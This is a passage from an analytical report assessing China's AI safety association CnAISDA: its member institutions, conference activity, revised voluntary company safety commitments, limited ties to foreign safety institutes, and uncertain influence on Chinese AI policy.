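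The technical half of his case rests on Shanghai AI Lab. Evaluators of frontier models need to understand training systems, saved versions of a model and what happens inside it, which is hard to learn by typing questions into a public chatbot. A laboratory that trains large models gains this knowledge through that work. Shanghai AI Lab also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's group has produced ForesightSafety Bench, which covers catastrophic and existential risks.

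The Canadian and French examples support Triolo, since they show that a country can take part in international work on AI safety without copying the British institute.

Triolo's argument is weaker on independence, as he largely concedes. Shanghai AI Lab competes with the companies it would judge and has no known power to demand their models before release. He also found little public evidence that the lab's findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

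CnAISDA's lack of legal authority is a less serious weakness than it sounds, because the British institute has none either. But the British institute sells no models, so developers can give it access without showing their work to a rival. It also has a record of getting access, although a 17-day interruption showed how fragile that access is. Shanghai AI Lab has published no comparable record.

Chinese regulation doesn't fill the gap. In an interview that ChinAI highlighted, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing. This may be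 true, although they have an obvious interest in saying so.

It is also unclear how much of the network belongs to CnAISDA. Triolo counts Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as part of the network, and Singer and colleagues say it works like a safety institute for the city and appears to evaluate Chinese models. But CnAISDA does not list the institute as a member, so it cannot count the institute's work as its own.

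Triolo himself says China still has to combine these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent testing, comparable to the British institute or private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. That capability could be a network rather than a single office. But a foreign government would still want to know who in China can examine a dangerous model before its release, and nobody there has yet publicly shown that they can.

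## What has CnAISDA done since its launch?

In June 2025, four months after the Paris launch, Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, based on how seriously the country's top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) that July and whether concrete commitments followed.

The leaders did little that was new. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, acknowledged widespread attention to AI's risks, and argued that humans should always control the technology. But Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found his main messages very similar to those of the year before, before CnAISDA existed. The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The plan came out under the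 conference's name rather than the central government's, and no agency took public responsibility for carrying it out.

Concrete commitments did follow, though they came from companies, at a session that CnAISDA organised.

### The July 2025 plenary

CnAISDA ran the conference's three-hour plenary on development and safety, which Concordia AI called CnAISDA's "first major publicized activity" since the launch. None of the conference's main forums or plenaries had explicitly focused on safety before. The plenary made safety more prominent, but the number of smaller forums on AI safety and governance barely changed. Concordia AI counted 16 that year and 15 the year before.

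The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, and the heads of CAICT and CCID. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI thought this warning was significant because of CAICT's role in testing and standards. Huo Fupeng, the NDRC official who confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, praised the "45-degree law" of Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, under which safety should improve in proportion to AI's abilities.

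Singer's team wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA's panels with foreign experts were well attended. The panellists discussed technical verification and the systemic risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. Bringing such people together is the achievement most clearly attributable to CnAISDA itself.

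### The revised company commitments

The plenary's most specific product was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, had released the original version in December 2024, two months before CnAISDA's launch. That version closely resembled the commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

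| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments 1–5 | Safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, model transparency | Unchanged |
| Commitment 6 | Advance frontier safety research, with agents and embodied AI (such as robots) as examples | Also prevent risks "in frontier fields" and do more to assess abuse in high-risk settings; no examples |
| Commitment 7 | None | Join global dialogues on AI safety and share good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks |
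| Signatories | 17 | 22, by Concordia AI's count |

The sixth commitment became broader and vaguer. Companies now promise to prevent frontier risks as well as study them, but the text doesn't define those risks, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise. The seventh suits an association that exists mainly for dialogue, but a company could meet it by attending conferences and describing its methods, without making any model safer.

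Since March 2025, CAICT had been collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments, and a new website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these disclosures relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies. An outsider could not tell from them whether a particular developer had tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it.

Analysts give different accounts of who signed the revised version. Concordia AI reported that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An Xin and ZTE) had joined the 17, including DeepSeek, that signed the 2024 version. Singer's team, however, wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round". Both statements would be true if the website listed everyone who had signed either version, since DeepSeek would then count among the 22 without having endorsed the new text. This seems the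 most likely explanation, but neither Concordia AI nor Singer's team explained whether the original companies had to sign again, so DeepSeek's support for the revision is unconfirmed.

Compliance matters more than the number of signatories. According to Singer's team, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

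CnAISDA deserves only part of the credit for the scheme. CAICT and the alliance ran it before CnAISDA existed, collected the companies' practices and launched the website, while CnAISDA provided its backing and a prominent stage. The alliance has since led a separate set of commitments on agent safety, which 13 companies signed in February 2026, with no reported role for CnAISDA.

CnAISDA partly passed the Carnegie test. The conference gave safety a better platform and companies revised their promises, but neither shows that CnAISDA had changed the leadership's priorities. In October 2025 Singer's team concluded that CnAISDA, like China's AI safety community more broadly, had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of potentially global scale. That conclusion was fair, since CnAISDA's record consisted of a launch and a conference session.

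### Activity in 2026

The next global AI summit after Paris, held in India in February 2026, would have been an obvious place for CnAISDA to represent China. *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of the institute, served as the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups, and a colleague, Wang Jingyu, attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. The account identifies both by their Tsinghua posts and does not mention CnAISDA.

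CnAISDA did appear in a smaller meeting at Tsinghua the following month. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), unnamed experts from CnAISDA joined a discussion with the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that works on frontier AI governance and international cooperation. Xu Peng, an engineer at CAICT, spoke about AI governance and safety practices. The visitors presented research on international agreements to address extreme AI risks and on ways to verify compliance. The meeting produced no announced result. The Tsinghua institute called the association the "China AI Development & Safety Association" this time, so its English name was still not settled a year after the launch.

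CnAISDA's main known activity in 2026 was a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, held at WAIC on 18 July. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of four co-hosts, reported more than 70 participants. Yao opened the meeting by describing a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models. He also named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own thinking. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, discussed safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

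The programme was more technical than the Paris launch. Participants also discussed mutual recognition of safety standards and what role AI safety research institutions should play, a question CnAISDA has yet to settle for itself. But the research they heard about came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The hosts wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", without naming any study it had carried out or commissioned.

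There is no public sign that CnAISDA has run a joint test, published a technical report or hired its own staff. As late as October 2025, Singer's team could find no Chinese-language website for it. People close to the association continue to publish substantial work under other organisations' names. Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's listed experts, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report to which CAICT and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group contributed. One might expect CnAISDA to publish a report on frontier risks by Chinese and foreign experts, but the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, published this one through its own AI committee.

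CnAISDA also has a low profile in the most detailed English-language coverage of Chinese AI safety, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter's archive lists Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* report of 14 July 2026, a special edition on WAIC two weeks later, and several briefs on AI talks between China and the United States. Their headlines mention Xi Jinping, China's AI regulator, export controls and the third version of the national AI safety framework, but not CnAISDA. This is weak evidence on its own, because headlines show only what the editors considered most newsworthy. But the full text of the spring issue, AI Safety in China #26, does not mention CnAISDA either, although it covers work by three of the association's members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua.

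### Contact with foreign institutes

The foreigners at the July 2026 meeting came from embassies and from conference delegations, which included people from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. That is good attendance for an evening workshop, and it suggests CnAISDA can bring together people whose governments are wary of one another. But the hosts did not report that any foreign safety institute took part, so the meeting is not evidence of a working relationship with one.

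CnAISDA has no known formal role in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which left China out in November 2024. When CnAISDA launched, DigiChina described China's involvement in the institutes' meetings and joint tests as uncertain, and no later announcement has changed that. The United States had committed $11 million to the network, but Singer and colleagues noted that $3.8 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled.

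The US has put one member, BAAI, on a trade blacklist, which makes cooperation with Americans even harder. Officials generally justify such listings by citing an organisation's ties to foreign military activity. Singer's team pointed out that the line between permitted discussion and forbidden technology transfer is unclear for a subject as technical as AI. A joint test might require partners to exchange software, data or details of a model's weaknesses, and a cautious lawyer could object to any of these. Foreign institutes could work with the other seven members instead, but CnAISDA is less useful as a contact point when one of its leading laboratories is legally risky to deal with.

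In a collection written with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin found that by July 2026 trade blacklists and export controls had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Removing organisations from the blacklists was the goodwill gesture Chinese contacts requested most often. Graylin's examples are companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, so BAAI might not be removed first even if Washington agreed to removals.

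Much of the contact between Chinese and American experts bypasses CnAISDA. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) dates the center's work with the Brookings Institution to October 2019, more than five years before CnAISDA's launch. In early 2026, the center, which Fu Ying leads at Tsinghua, and Xue's institute joined Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Oxford groups for an unofficial workshop on AI crises, on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. People from CnAISDA's circle are thus doing the work it was set up to do, but under the names of their existing institutions and through relationships they already had.

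There is some demand for a more formal arrangement. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Interest in mutual recognition at the July meeting also suggests this demand. If governments agreed to accept each other's test results, CnAISDA could help to arrange the Chinese side, but it would still need a laboratory to do the tests and an official body to accept the results.

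### Influence at home

Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that people around CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders. Their evidence was Xi's speech on AI and the Politburo session in April that year. Xi spoke about AI again in a keynote speech at WAIC in July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must be "always under human control", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

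In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi used a stronger term in the Chinese speech, "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). It was his first known mention of this risk for AI specifically, after a warning in January about future technologies in general. The ministry's English summary does not include the term.

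Arcesati nevertheless doubts that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks may hint at concern about flaws in the models themselves. But the day before, an essay in the party's leading theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Yao's worry about "cognitive erosion" fits this broader idea quite well, so the scientists' concerns and the party's may partly overlap.

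Other analysts give the speech more weight. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking", and said a leading safety researcher had joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought it significant that Xi gave AI risks a prominent place, because Chinese leaders had usually left them to the end of a speech. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so Beijing has to show foreign audiences that it takes the dangers seriously. If Lu is right, the progress of Chinese companies did more to cause the change than lobbying by safety experts. None of the contributors to the DigiChina forum attributes the change to CnAISDA.

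Regulators' actions are a better test of domestic influence than a speech. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators equated safety with control of information. Graylin concluded that Chinese officials were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control over AI, and more likely to take up proposals to stop criminals from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This is a serious objection to the claim that CnAISDA's experts have changed policy, although it rests on private conversations during one visit.

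The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, which suggests Graylin's picture may already be dated. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which AI Safety in China #24 summarises, had accepted that highly capable AI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

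Even if official concern is growing, it is hard to trace to CnAISDA. The association's founders called for early warning about dangerous systems in February 2025, before the Politburo discussed risk warning in April and Xi endorsed early warning in 2026. But Zhou Bowen had proposed warning lines for AI in 2024, and the party had called for a safety supervision system in July of that year. Officials could have taken the idea from either, or from their existing systems for other emergencies.

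Zhou's later career shows the same difficulty. In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety, created a working group on the subject and made Zhou its chair. Wei Kai of CAICT became one of four vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website lists both men among the association's leaders, so people from the association are now directly involved in drafting national standards. At the group's first meeting Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks and explore international recognition of test results.

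This is probably the best evidence that experts connected with CnAISDA have influence at home. But Zhou runs one of China's leading AI laboratories, and Wei comes from an institution that has long drafted standards, so either would have been a natural choice even without CnAISDA. The other three vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and a security testing centre, none of which is a CnAISDA member. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, data protection and services that imitate human companions, so Zhou's position does not guarantee that catastrophic risk will come first.

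Yao's influence also predates the association. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. In July 2025, Yao, Hinton and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. When Yao signed an international declaration on AI safety in London in 2026, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) identified Yao by two Tsinghua posts.

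Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to matter by raising its experts' standing. This is plausible but very hard to test, because those experts were already advising ministries, running laboratories and meeting party leaders. It would be clearer evidence if officials had adopted a rule or standard on CnAISDA's advice, or appointed someone because of their role there, but no such case is publicly known.
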